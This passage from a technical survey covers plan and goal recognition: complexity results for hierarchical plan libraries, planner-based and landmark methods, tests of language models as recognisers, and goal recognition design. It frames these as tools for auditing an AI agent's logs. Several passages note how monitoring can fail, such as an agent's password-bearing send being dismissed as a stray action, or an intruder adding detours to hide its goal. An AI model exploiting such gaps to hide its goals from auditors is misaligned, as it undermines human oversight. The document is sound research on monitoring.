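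| Methods known, few hubs | Fixed-parameter tractable | Long ordered sequences |
| Small width, with limits on depth, method length and initial tasks | Polynomial | Unlimited repetition, large tasks |
| Few hubs, with the same limits and few methods per task | Fixed-parameter tractable | Long ordered sequences, unlimited repetition, many alternative methods |
| No two steps of a method can produce the same action | Polynomial | Repeating an action within a plan |
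| Unordered steps share no actions, methods are short | Polynomial | Doing similar steps in any order |
| Variables allowed, but few per rule and all methods totally ordered | Polynomial | Tasks with many parameters, switching between tasks |
| Variables allowed, no empty methods | PSPACE-complete | Tasks that need no action |
| Variables and empty methods allowed | EXPTIME-complete | None |

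## Unfinished plans, missing actions and several goals at once

An observer watching an agent at work sees only the beginning of its plan. A goal still fits the log if the agent could complete that goal with further actions, but for HTNs in general, no algorithm can always decide whether it could.

Behnke and colleagues prove that prefix recognition is undecidable for HTNs by considering an empty log. Every plan begins with the empty log, so recognizing it as a prefix requires deciding whether the library has any executable plan. This problem, called plan existence, is undecidable for HTNs.

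The problem is still semi-decidable, because a program can try all sequences of decompositions, shortest first, until it finds a plan whose first actions match the log. While the program is running, the observer cannot tell whether no such plan exists for the goal or the search has not reached it yet.

An observer who knows that the agent has finished only needs to solve plan verification, which is NP-complete. A limit on the number of remaining actions has a similar effect. If an agent can make at most 50 more tool calls, a proposed explanation can include those calls, and a checker can verify it quickly.

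### Why the search may never end

In *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, Geier and Bercher adapt a 1996 proof that plan existence is undecidable. The proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether the two share a sentence.

They build a library in which the agent works through both grammars side by side. Each word becomes two actions, one per grammar. For example, read₁ makes the fact "read" true and passes the turn to the second grammar. The action read₂ requires that fact, removes it and passes the turn back. An executable plan, such as "read₁, read₂, edit₁, edit₂", must therefore produce the same sentence from both grammars.

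Suppose the first grammar generates any number of reads followed by the same number of edits, and the second generates only sentences with an odd number of words. Every sentence from the first grammar has an even number of words, so the two share no sentence and there is no plan. A person can see this, but a search through longer and longer plans will never establish it, and no algorithm can determine for every pair of grammars whether they share a sentence.

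The construction needs recursion, so that the grammars have infinitely many sentences. It also needs two tasks that the agent can interleave, and preconditions and effects to compare the words that the two tasks generate. If any of these is missing, prefix recognition becomes decidable.

Without preconditions, it is easy to check whether a plan exists. The observer marks every task that has a method consisting only of actions and marked tasks, and repeats this until no new tasks are marked. The library has a plan if the initial task ends up marked. *Recognizing Shuffled Languages* (Berglund, Björklund and Högberg, 2011) proves a similar result for automata that combine recursion with interleaving.

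Prefix recognition without preconditions is NP-complete if the order of steps is free. It is NP-hard because every plan in the vertex cover reduction has the same length as the log, so the log is a prefix of a plan only if it is a complete plan. It is in NP because an explanation only has to list the methods that lead to logged actions, and the agent only has to be able to finish the other tasks later. If the order is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time with Earley's chart.

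Preconditions make it much harder to infer a plan from an unfinished log. The last column of the table uses bounds for plan existence that *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Alford, Bercher and Aha, 2015) lists for libraries without variables. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

| Library | Complete log | Unfinished log, no preconditions | Unfinished log, with preconditions |
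|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, no recursion | Polynomial | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed order, recursion | Polynomial | Polynomial | EXPTIME-complete |
| Free order, no recursion | NP-complete | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Free order, recursion | NP-complete | NP-complete | Undecidable |

If the log ends before the plan is complete, the observer must check the preconditions of the logged actions and also find actions that would complete the plan. Finding them is itself a planning problem, and the remaining plan may be exponentially long.

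Plan existence stays decidable for some forms of recursion, even with preconditions and free order. Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of "End-Recursive" HTN Problems*, consider libraries in which each method contains at most one task that needs further decomposition. If this task comes last in every method, or first in every method, plan existence is PSPACE-complete, even if the agent starts with several tasks at once. But if some methods put it first and others last, the problem becomes undecidable unless the agent starts with a single task. A task can then grow at both ends, for instance by adding a read at the front and an edit at the back, and two such tasks side by side are enough for the comparison of grammars that makes the problem undecidable. An assistant that edits and tests until its tests pass needs recursion only at the end, so an observer can still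 decide plan existence when the assistant runs several of these loops at once.

Prefix recognition also assumes that the agent can succeed. Suppose editing requires write access, which the agent lacks and cannot get. After "list, read", only REPORT fits, because REPAIR has no executable plan. But an agent that does not know it lacks access may well be attempting a repair. An observer who wants to know what the agent is trying to do could ignore the preconditions of future actions. This keeps REPAIR as a candidate and reduces the complexity to that of the third column.

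### Making a planner reproduce the log

In *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues use an ordinary HTN planner as a recogniser. They add a new initial task with one method for each candidate goal, so the planner has to choose one. They also change the actions so that every plan must contain the log.

For the log "list, read", the translation adds three facts, "0 seen", "1 seen" and "2 seen", and a copy of each logged action. Only "0 seen" is true at the start. The copy of list requires "0 seen" and replaces it with "1 seen", and the copy of read requires "1 seen" and replaces it with "2 seen". The original actions all require "2 seen", as does a closing action at the end of every plan. Wherever a method contained an action, the planner may now use either the original or a matching copy. Every solution therefore begins with the two logged actions, and the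 goal can be read from its first decomposition. Like the Earley recogniser, a planner that prefers short plans will return REPORT for this log.

The translation adds no recursion and preserves fixed orders, so the plan-existence bounds for the empty log also apply to every unfinished log.

If the observer may have missed some actions, the ordinary actions keep their original preconditions and the planner can place them anywhere. The log "list, edit" has no explanation if every action is visible. If gaps are allowed, it fits REPAIR, with an unseen read between the two actions and a test that is either unseen or still to come. The observer no longer needs to know whether the agent has finished, because future actions are treated as missing from the log too. Parsers can also handle gaps. If every action in a context-free grammar has an alternative rule that produces nothing, the grammar accepts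 logs with any number of missing actions.

Höller and colleagues tested their recogniser on 100 plans from each of two domains, the disaster-response domain Monroe and the cooking domain Kitchen. They created one problem for every possible length of each plan's log and allowed ten minutes per problem. The planner solved 84% of the Monroe problems, in a median of 43 seconds, and 99% of the Kitchen problems, in a median of 3.7 seconds. It solved most Monroe problems even though the domain satisfies none of the usual restrictions that would make plan existence decidable. For the other 16% of Monroe problems, the observer learns nothing about the goal, because running out of time does not show that there is no plan.

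The researchers then deleted a fifth of the logged actions at random. The planner solved 85% of the Kitchen problems and 61% of the Monroe problems, although for Monroe the researchers had raised the time limit to 15 minutes and left out one troublesome goal. The missing actions lowered the share of goals recognised correctly in short logs, but the recogniser did nearly as well as before on long Monroe logs.

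They left out the goal of providing a particular person with heating. Its method looks up where the person is, restores the electricity there and turns on the heat, so the person's name never appears in the log. If two people are at the same place, no recogniser can determine which of them the agent is helping, however fast its planner is.

### Allowing actions that serve no goal

The translation requires every logged action to belong to the plan, so one stray action could make the recogniser infer that the agent is making a pudding as well as carbonara, or find no explanation at all. The alternative is to let the planner insert actions that no method accounts for.

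Geier and Bercher prove that unrestricted insertion of actions makes plan existence decidable. Suppose a method decomposes INSPECT into a read and another INSPECT, and the agent reads three files this way. The observer can cut out the repeated INSPECTs, keep one read and treat the other two as inserted actions. Any plan can be rebuilt like this from a decomposition in which no task occurs inside itself, and there are only finitely many such decompositions. The number of inserted actions can also be limited, because a plan never needs to pass through the same state twice between two actions from the decomposition. A program can therefore decide whether a plan exists by checking every candidate up to a certain length.

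According to Alford and colleagues, plan existence with insertion is NEXPTIME-complete if the order of tasks is free and PSPACE-complete if it is fixed. Both problems are harder without insertion, where the first is undecidable and the second is EXPTIME-complete.

Allowing for unfinished plans and stray actions means that fewer goals can be ruled out. The log "list, read, edit, test" now fits REPORT, with edit and test as stray actions and a send still to come. In a library without preconditions, every unfinished log fits every achievable goal, because the agent might not have started on its plan yet. Recognition is then trivial, but it doesn't narrow down the agent's goal.

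The observer therefore has to limit or penalise stray actions, for example by giving them a low probability, as Zhang and colleagues do. In the last example, REPAIR leaves no action unexplained and REPORT leaves two, so a limit of one excludes REPORT. But such a limit can hide what an auditor is looking for. With the log "list, read, send, edit, test", the same limit lets the observer explain the log as a repair and dismiss the send as stray, even if the send was the most important action because the message contained a password.

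### Several goals at once

The auditor could instead suppose that the agent had a second goal. For example, the log "read, read, edit, send, test" doesn't fit any single goal, or one plan followed by another, but it fits a REPAIR and a REPORT that the agent carried out at the same time. Either read can belong to the repair, and the other then belongs to the report.

| | read | read | edit | send | test |
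|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | REPAIR | REPORT | REPAIR | REPORT | REPAIR |
| Second explanation | REPORT | REPAIR | REPAIR | REPORT | REPAIR |

Both explanations contain the same two goals, so goal recognition succeeds even though plan recognition fails. Which explanation is correct may still matter. If the first read opened a program and the second opened a list of customers, the agent is reporting on the customers only under the first explanation.

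Höller and colleagues handle logs that mix several goals by treating a set of unordered tasks as one candidate goal and letting the planner interleave the tasks' steps. The observer must list every combination of tasks in advance.

For the example library, an observer can keep counts instead of the list. Every open job is at one of three stages: the agent has listed the folder but not yet read a file, has finished the inspection, or has edited but not tested. Jobs at the same stage are interchangeable, so the observer needs only the number of jobs at each stage. After the two reads in the log, two jobs have finished inspection. The edit moves one of them to the last stage, the send completes the other, and the test completes the edited job. A log of 100 actions allows at most 101³ combinations of these three numbers, or about a million, however many jobs the agent runs at once.

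The exponent depends on the library, because each further stage needs another counter. Björklund and Högberg show in *Shuffle Languages for Plan Recognition* that the problem is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of times a non-recursive library interleaves its parts. The exponent therefore probably has to grow with this number.

Recursion makes interleaved goals even harder to recognise. If an agent has to undo any number of changes in reverse order, the observer needs a context-free library to describe it, because the observer must remember the whole sequence of changes. Berglund and colleagues prove that recognising an interleaving of two context-free languages is NP-complete, even for some fixed pairs of languages. Only the log varies for these pairs, so preparing the library in advance cannot make recognition polynomial unless P = NP.

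An ordinary parser fails here because the part of the log that covers a task now has gaps, and the number of possible gap patterns grows exponentially.

The problem can be solved in polynomial time if one of the two languages is context-free and the other is regular, meaning that a fixed number of states is enough to track its progress, as in a loop of editing and testing. The parser also records the regular job's state at the start and end of each stretch of the log, and it joins two neighbouring stretches only if the first ends in the state where the second begins. Two recursive jobs are also easy to separate if every action is labelled with its job, because the observer can then split the log and parse each part on its own.

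### Several agents

When several agents act together, the observer may not know which of them form a team, even though the log usually records which agent took each action. In *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle represent the log as a grid with a column for each agent and a row for each time step. A team plan is a smaller grid, and an explanation divides the log among team plans so that each action belongs to exactly one plan.

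Suppose six agents each perform one action, numbered 1 to 6. Team plan A consists of actions 1, 2, 3 and 4, plan B of 1, 2 and 5, and plan C of 3, 4 and 6. The only explanation is B and C, because A would leave agents 5 and 6 without a plan. Choosing plans so that each agent belongs to exactly one is the exact cover problem, which is NP-complete. The proof by Banerjee and colleagues holds even if every team has three members and the library lists each plan in full, with no hierarchy and no unordered steps. So although writing out every permitted order makes recognition polynomial for one agent, with a huge library, it does not help with many agents.

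*The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* shows that recognition takes polynomial time for any fixed number of agents with context-free plans, but is NP-complete if the number can vary, even for a single time step. The first result is consistent with the NP-completeness of recognizing two interleaved context-free languages, because the columns of the grid already separate the agents' actions and each agent works on one plan at a time. When a single agent switches between two recursive jobs, there are no columns to separate the actions of one job from those of the other.

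Requiring an observer to explain every agent's actions can change the observer's conclusion. Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2012), in *Efficient Context Free Parsing of Multi-agent Activities for Team and Plan Recognition*, describe three people at a bank. One stands guard, one collects money and one makes threats, and then all three leave in a car. The actions of the first two fit a routine money pickup, which is much more common than a robbery. An observer who may ignore the third person will therefore always choose the pickup, but one who must explain all three will choose the robbery.

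For larger groups, Banerjee and colleagues obtain polynomial time by restricting which agents can work together. They assume a network of social links in which every team lies along a path. If 20 agents form a line, there are only 210 possible teams of neighbours, instead of more than a million teams without the restriction. The observer can parse each team's actions separately, then work along the line to find the best division into teams. The result also covers stars and trees of limited depth, and it holds even if the log ends before the agents finish their plans.

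In a star, one leader has a link to each of the other agents, so a path can contain the leader and at most two others. The restriction therefore excludes any single plan in which a leader directs ten agents, and the result does not cover it.

The teams must also stay the same throughout the log. If agents can change teams, recognition is NP-complete even when the agents form a line. Each team plan covers a block of neighbouring agents over a stretch of time. The observer has to fill the grid of agents and time steps with such blocks, which is as hard as tiling a floor with given rectangles.

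## Recognising goals without a plan library: planners and language models

The designer of a plan library has to foresee every way an agent might reach each goal. An observer who only wants to know the goal can have a planner find them instead. The planner needs the starting state, a description of what each action requires and changes, and a list of candidate goals, each of which is a set of facts the agent may want to make true. With only these inputs, any sequence of actions that ends at the goal counts as a plan, however roundabout, so most logs fit most goals. The observer therefore assumes that the agent is reasonably efficient.

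In the file example, suppose a read makes "contents known" true. An edit requires "contents known" and makes "file changed" true. A test requires "file changed" and makes "tests passed" true. A send requires "contents known" and makes "report sent" true. No other action depends on listing the folder. REPAIR is now the goal of making both "file changed" and "tests passed" true, and REPORT is the goal of making "report sent" true. A planner will find that both goals need a read, even though the observer has no method specifying that they begin with an inspection.

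### Comparing the costs of two plans

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) assumes a perfectly efficient agent. A goal fits the log if one of its lowest-cost plans contains the logged actions in the same order, possibly with other actions in between. To test this, a planner computes the lowest cost of reaching the goal, first with any plan and then with only plans that contain the log. The goal fits if the two costs are equal. In one example, an agent restacks six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 moves, but only "tray" has a 14-move plan that contains the three logged moves.

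This test fails if the agent wastes even one action. The optimal plans in the file example are "read, edit, test" and "read, send". Neither includes "list", so the test rules out both goals when the log is "list, read".

A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner turned the test into a probability. For each goal G and log O, they compute the difference

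Δ(G) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O),

where c(G, O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the log, and c(G, not O) is the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The likelihood of the log is then

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G))),

where a larger β means that the agent avoids extra cost more strictly. Bayes' rule turns the likelihoods into posteriors. With β = 1, equal priors and a cost of 1 per action, the file example gives the following results.

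| Log so far | Δ for REPAIR | Δ for REPORT | Probability of REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| list, read | 4 − 3 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.50 |
| list, read, edit | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.69 |
| list, read, edit, test | 4 − 3 = 1 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0.85 |

The first two actions leave the goals tied, as they did with the library. After the edit, an observer with the library would be certain of REPAIR. The planner-based observer is not, because an agent that wants to send a report could have made a pointless edit first. The probability it assigns to REPAIR depends on β, which the observer has to choose. With β = 3, the probability is 0.95.

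The method compares plans that fit the log with plans that avoid it because an action can be more likely under one goal than another. Suppose an agent on a grid moves one square up. Its destination could be three squares straight above the starting point, or three squares up and two to the left. The move lies on a shortest path to both, so the 2009 test cannot distinguish them. But avoiding the move would add two moves to the path to the first destination and none to the path to the second, since the agent could go left first. The differences in path length are therefore −2 and 0, and with β = 1 the first destination has a probability of 64%.

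Ramírez and Geffner also describe an agent that wanders to one of six destinations along a path that is not the shortest route to any of them. The 2009 test rejects all six. The probabilistic version favours several wrong destinations at first and settles on the right one after 11 moves.

The method's likelihoods are approximate because it considers only one plan that contains the log and one that doesn't. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one contains the log, the formula gives a likelihood of 1/2, but an agent that picks among the four at random would produce the log 1/4 of the time.

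The planner must solve two problems per goal, or 40 for a list of 20 goals. In a test with six blocks and 20 possible words, an exact planner took 20 to 35 minutes per log, and the true word was always among the most probable. A fast planner that accepts the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but it missed the true word in 27% of cases even when the log was complete. Such a planner may return a needlessly long plan for either problem, and an error of a few moves can reverse the sign of Δ.

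Another of their tests is closer to an auditor's work. A simulated hacker tries to break into servers, vandalise them or steal information, and the observer has about 15 candidate goals, some of which combine several attacks. With only 10% of the hacker's actions in the log, the true goal was always among those ranked most probable, and on average 1.8 goals tied for first. The exact planner needed 26 seconds. But the simulated hackers always followed an optimal plan. A real intruder could add detours to hide the goal, which would violate the assumption the method relies on.

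### What the observer gives up

Planning with this kind of action model is PSPACE-complete, and according to *Parameterized Complexity and Kernel Bounds for Hard Planning Problems* (2012) it remains at least NP-hard under various restrictions. Goal recognition by planning has the same difficulty, whereas an observer with a totally ordered library can parse a log in polynomial time because the library's designer has already worked out the plans.

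In *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016), Ramírez and Geffner caution against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison, since modern planners solve many problems quickly even though planning is hard in the worst case. They translated plan libraries into ordinary planning problems by adding actions that start and finish each task, and they limited the depth of the hierarchy. On four small libraries for robot football, a planner took at most 0.2 seconds to decide whether a log fitted the library.

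The added actions also record which task each step belongs to, much as an HTN planner's decomposition does. Without a library, the observer gets a goal and possibly a flat list of actions that reaches it. For "list, read, edit, test", a planner can identify REPAIR but has no basis for grouping the first two actions into an inspection. The observer also loses any knowledge of the agent's habits, because an action model allows every plan that works, whereas a library can exclude those the agent never uses.

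In exchange, the observer can easily handle an agent with two goals that share a step. The plan "read, edit, test, send" achieves the combined goal of repairing the file and sending a report, using one read for both purposes, whereas a parser would need two reads.

### Landmarks

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) uses landmarks to avoid running a planner for every goal. A landmark of a goal is a fact that must become true, or an action that the agent must perform, in every plan for that goal. In the file example, the action landmarks of REPAIR are read, edit and test, and those of REPORT are read and send. The list action is not a landmark of either goal.

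The simplest score for a goal is the share of its landmarks that the agent has already reached. After "list, read", REPAIR scores 1/3 and REPORT scores 1/2, because the score favours goals with few landmarks when the log contains only steps that the goals share. After an edit, REPAIR rises to 2/3 and overtakes REPORT. Pereira and colleagues also give more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals have. If the weight is one divided by the number of goals that share the landmark, the read counts half, and the scores after "list, read" are 0.2 for REPAIR and 0.33 for REPORT. REPORT still scores higher, although the log contains no evidence favouring it over REPAIR.

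One can test whether an action is a landmark by removing it from the model and checking whether the agent can still reach the goal. This check is a planning problem, so finding all landmarks is as hard as planning. The check becomes easy in a simplified model where actions never make a fact false, because the set of reachable facts can then only grow. Every real plan also works in the simplified model, so any landmark found there is also a landmark in the original model, though the method may miss others.

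The observer needs to extract the landmarks only once per problem. Scoring time is then proportional to the number of goals times the number of landmarks per goal times the length of the log. With 20 goals, 16 landmarks per goal and a log of 15 actions, scoring takes 4,800 comparisons. Pereira and colleagues also use landmarks to discard unlikely goals before a slower planner examines the rest.

Recognising goals by their landmarks does not require the agent to be efficient, since even a wasteful plan has to pass through them. But if an agent can reach a goal in many different ways, the goal may have few landmarks, and then most of the log will not affect that goal's score.

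### An early test on Unix users

As early as 1995, Lesh and Etzioni presented a recogniser that needs no plan library. It assumes only that every action contributes to the goal, either directly or by making a later action possible. It draws an arrow from one action to another if the first can establish something the second needs, and from an action to a goal if the action can establish part of that goal. It then rejects a goal if at least one logged action has no path of arrows to it. This takes polynomial time. If the assumptions hold, the recogniser never rejects a goal that fits the log, though it may keep some that do not.

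They asked students to carry out tasks with Unix commands and gave the recogniser 249 candidate goals. It took an average of 1.4 seconds per command on a computer of the time. It rejected every goal that was inconsistent with the logs, so a better algorithm could not have ruled out any more under the same assumptions, but it seldom narrowed the list to one goal. For example, students looking for a file called "core" only changed folders and listed their contents, and more than half of the goals still fitted when they had finished.

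The remaining goals sometimes had a useful part in common. When students searched for a file that contained the word "motivating" and whose name ended in ".tex", 37 goals remained after their first text search, and all of them involved finding a file that contained some word. On average, this common part became clear 12 commands before the students finished, early enough for an assistant to help.

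### Inverse planning and the number of goals

Psychologists developed a similar approach, known as Bayesian inverse planning, to explain how people understand one another's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that observers expect others to plan approximately rationally, given their beliefs, and use Bayes' rule to infer goals from actions.

Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues analysed the complexity of inferring an agent's goals from its actions in the supplementary material for *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*. They assume that the observer already knows how probable each action is under each goal. Finding the most probable goal takes polynomial time if the agent pursues one goal at a time, even if that goal changes along the way, but the problem is NP-hard if the agent may pursue any number of goals at once.

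Their proof translates 3-SAT into inverse planning. Each true-or-false variable becomes a goal that the agent either has or lacks. Each condition becomes a logged action, which the agent performs exactly when its goals satisfy the condition. An observer who finds a combination of goals that explains all the actions has therefore solved the 3-SAT problem.

Inference becomes tractable if the agent has few goals at once and each can take few values. With k goals and g possible values for each, there are at most g<sup>k</sup> combinations, which is 1,000 for three goals with ten values each but 10<sup>20</sup> for twenty such goals. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017) report in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* that inference is also tractable if each goal has few possible values and the best explanation is very probable. A short log alone does not make inference tractable. Even approximating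 the most probable explanation is intractable in general, as Blokpoel (2010) points out in a thesis on the same model.

These results leave out the work of calculating the probabilities, which requires planning. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) limits this work by assuming that the agent also has limited time to plan. If the agent spends at most B units of computation on planning at each step, an observer can simulate it for G goals over T steps in time proportional to G · B · T. With 1,000 goals, a budget of 100 and a log of 50 actions, this comes to 5 million units.

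That is still too slow if the agent could be spelling any word in the dictionary. The recogniser in this work therefore uses the agent's actions to generate possible goals. When the agent places the letter i on top of n, for example, the recogniser proposes "pink" and then checks whether the agent's actions support it. The recogniser no longer needs a complete list of goals in advance, but it may miss the true goal if no action leads it to propose that goal.

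### Language models as recognisers

A language model is trained on a large amount of text about how people pursue goals, so an observer could show it the log and ask what the agent's goal is. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with four models and no training examples. Two were OpenAI's commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B, were small models that anyone can download. The study compared all four with the landmark method of Pereira and colleagues.

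They used four domains:

- *Blocks World*, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks, with about 20 candidate goals and 15 actions per complete log.
- *Campus*, in which an agent moves around a university, with 2 goals and 5 actions.
- *Driverlog*, in which drivers and trucks deliver packages, with 7 goals and 22 actions.
- *Dock-Worker Robots*, a cargo-handling domain, with 7 goals and 52 actions.

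The logs contained 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the agent's actions, with gaps at random positions. Each model received a formal description of the actions, the starting state, the candidate goals and the log. It had to score every goal so that the scores added up to one, list the goal or goals with the highest score, and then explain its reasoning. The answer counted as correct if the true goal was on this list.

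Under this criterion, a recogniser that always returned every goal would be right every time, so the researchers also report each recogniser's precision and the number of goals it returned. Precision is the chance that a goal picked at random from those returned is the correct one. It is 100% for a correct answer with one goal, 25% for a correct answer with four goals, and zero for a wrong answer. The table gives averages over all problems, with accuracy and precision in percent.

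| | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, 100% seen | Goals returned, 10% | Goals returned, 100% | Precision, 10% | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 98.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 96.9 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 78.5 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 44.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 24.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

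With 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS was correct far more often than the landmark method, but it returned nearly four times as many goals. An observer who had to choose one goal would have done better with landmarks. When the share of visible actions rose from 10% to 30%, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 47% to 37% because it returned 2.0 goals instead of 4.6, but its precision improved.

Gusmão and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o's flat accuracy that it relied on general knowledge and failed to use the additional evidence. This seems right for Dock-Worker Robots, where its precision with a complete log was 13%, about the same as picking one of the seven goals at random. In Blocks World, however, GPT-4o must have made some use of the extra actions, because it returned 2.0 goals on average with a complete log, compared with 5.3 with 10% of the log, and was correct about as often.

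The models made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case it gave all goals the same score on the grounds that none mentioned a certain block, although several did. GPT-5.4 reasoned better about gaps in the log but tended to commit to a goal too early, and once narrowed the list to a few goals, including the right one, then chose a wrong one. GPT-OSS usually counted how many facts of each goal were true after the logged actions, which led to errors when an intermediate state happened to match another goal. Qwen often returned nothing, so its low accuracy partly reflects a failure to produce an answer in the required format. All four models gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list.

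Some of the mistakes may be due to the prompt, which did not specify that actions could be missing or whether the agent had finished. In one problem with a complete log, the agent had built exactly the tower that one goal required, but GPT-5.4 chose a goal with a taller tower because it assumed the agent would continue. In another problem, GPT-OSS detected that the logged actions were impossible as a continuous sequence and gave all 21 goals the same score.

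The researchers also asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model could reason first only if it did so before starting its answer. GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. Its lead over the larger models may therefore come from longer reasoning, though Qwen produced even more text and did worst. The researchers ran each problem only once and did not test asking for the reasoning first. The landmark method took less than 5 seconds per problem, GPT-5.4 took between 7 and 18 seconds, and GPT-OSS took up to 201 seconds on the researchers' own computer.

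AI companies have since released stronger models, which may well make fewer of these mistakes. They have less room to improve on the shortest logs, because more of the candidate goals fit them. In Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 Blocks World tests, which also had about 20 candidate goals, an average of 10.3 goals had an optimal plan that fitted the log when it contained 10% of the actions. With complete logs, the average was 1.2.

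## When different plans leave the same log

The log "list, read" is consistent with both REPAIR and REPORT in the example library, and unlimited computing power would not help the observer tell them apart. By contrast, logs from the vertex cover reduction can contain enough information to determine the answer, but the observer has no known fast way to find it.

Two explanations with different goals prove that a complete log is ambiguous, but showing that only one goal fits requires ruling out all the others. If a search runs out of time after finding one goal, the observer therefore doesn't know whether the log is ambiguous.

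*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) measures in bits how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its goal. If REPAIR and REPORT are equally likely, an observer needs one bit to identify the goal. The observer still needs that whole bit after seeing the log "list, read" and gets it once the log shows a send.

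The remaining uncertainty has two sources. Different behaviours can leave the same record, and a longer or more detailed log can reduce this uncertainty. Different goals can also lead to the same behaviour, which creates uncertainty that no log can reduce. If a hundred equally likely goals lead to only two behaviours, a log can provide at most one bit of information about the goal, but identifying one of the hundred takes about 6.6 bits.

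### Worst-case distinctiveness

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, asked how long an agent following an optimal plan can act before an observer can be certain of its goal. Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), is the length of the longest action sequence that begins optimal plans for two different goals. If the agent acts optimally and the observer sees every action from the start, a log longer than the wcd fits at most one goal.

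In their example, airport passengers walk from an entrance to either the domestic or the international gates, which lie on opposite sides of the far end of a hall. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, so the wcd is 4.

In the planner-based version of the file example, the optimal plans "read, edit, test" and "read, send" share only the read, so the wcd is 1. But an agent that follows a plan library may not choose the shortest plan, so *Plan Recognition Design* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) compares all the plans that a library allows. The example library then has a wcd of 2, because plans for both goals can start with "list, read". If INSPECT were recursive, the agent could read any number of files for either goal and the wcd would be infinite. Mirsky and colleagues avoid this by limiting recursion.

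They also measure how long the agent's full plan can remain uncertain. This is never shorter than the wcd, and in the Monroe domain it is 10, while the wcd is 6. One reason for the difference is that the same goal can have several plans. For example, an agent that restores electricity may or may not have to fetch fuel for the generator.

These are worst cases, and typical logs may reveal the goal much sooner. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Monroe, about three actions were enough. The wcd also depends on the number of different actions. In Mirsky and colleagues' artificial libraries, it averaged 0.8 with 100 actions and 3.7 with 20.

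Keren and colleagues calculate the wcd with an ordinary planner. They give it two agents that start together but have different goals, and they count each shared step as slightly less than a full step. The reduction is too small to justify a detour, so the solution with the lowest total keeps the agents together for as long as possible without wasting a step. The number of steps before they separate is the wcd for that pair of goals. In grid navigation problems, this method took 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 20.3 seconds for a search through the possible paths.

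### Changing the library or the environment

A designer can lower the example library's wcd from 2 to 1 by removing the method that lists the folder before reading. Removing the other method for INSPECT would leave it at 2. The designer could reach 0 by giving each goal its own kind of inspection, so the agent always lists the folder before a repair and never before a report. The first action would then reveal the goal. These changes work only if the agent follows the new rules. If the designer only deletes a method from the observer's library, the agent can still use it, and the observer will misinterpret the agent's actions or find no explanation for them.

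A more detailed log can also lower the wcd. Suppose the agent needs write access to a file it is going to edit, and the log records which kind of access it requested when it read the file. Only "list" is then ambiguous, so the wcd falls to 1, as long as the agent never requests access it does not need.

Keren and colleagues lower the wcd by forbidding actions, on the condition that the shortest plan for each goal gets no longer. In the airport, one barrier just inside the entrance forces passengers to turn at once and lowers the wcd from 4 to 0. No passenger has to walk further, because the shortest routes that begin with a turn are still open.

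They also tested the method on planning problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. It lowered the wcd in 21% of grid navigation problems, 47% of problems in a second grid domain, 14% of logistics problems and 9% of problems with lettered blocks. When the wcd fell, the average drop was one step in the blocks problems and about 3.4 steps in the others. Mirsky and colleagues removed rules from plan libraries instead. Removing one rule lowered the wcd of a robot football library from 2 to 1, but they could not lower the wcd of the Monroe library by removing any combination of up to four rules.

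The original method assumes that agents are efficient. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) also considers agents that may take a limited number of extra steps. If airport passengers may take two extra steps, the wcd rises from 4 to 6 and the single barrier no longer lowers it, though three barriers can still reduce it to 0. In a domain about moving goods between depots, the average wcd was 1.2 for efficient agents and 8.5 for agents allowed three extra steps.

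The 2019 work also covers observers who cannot see every action. Better sensors never raise the wcd. In a set of intrusion detection problems with some actions hidden, forbidding actions never lowered the wcd, but making up to four hidden actions visible lowered it in 71% of the problems.

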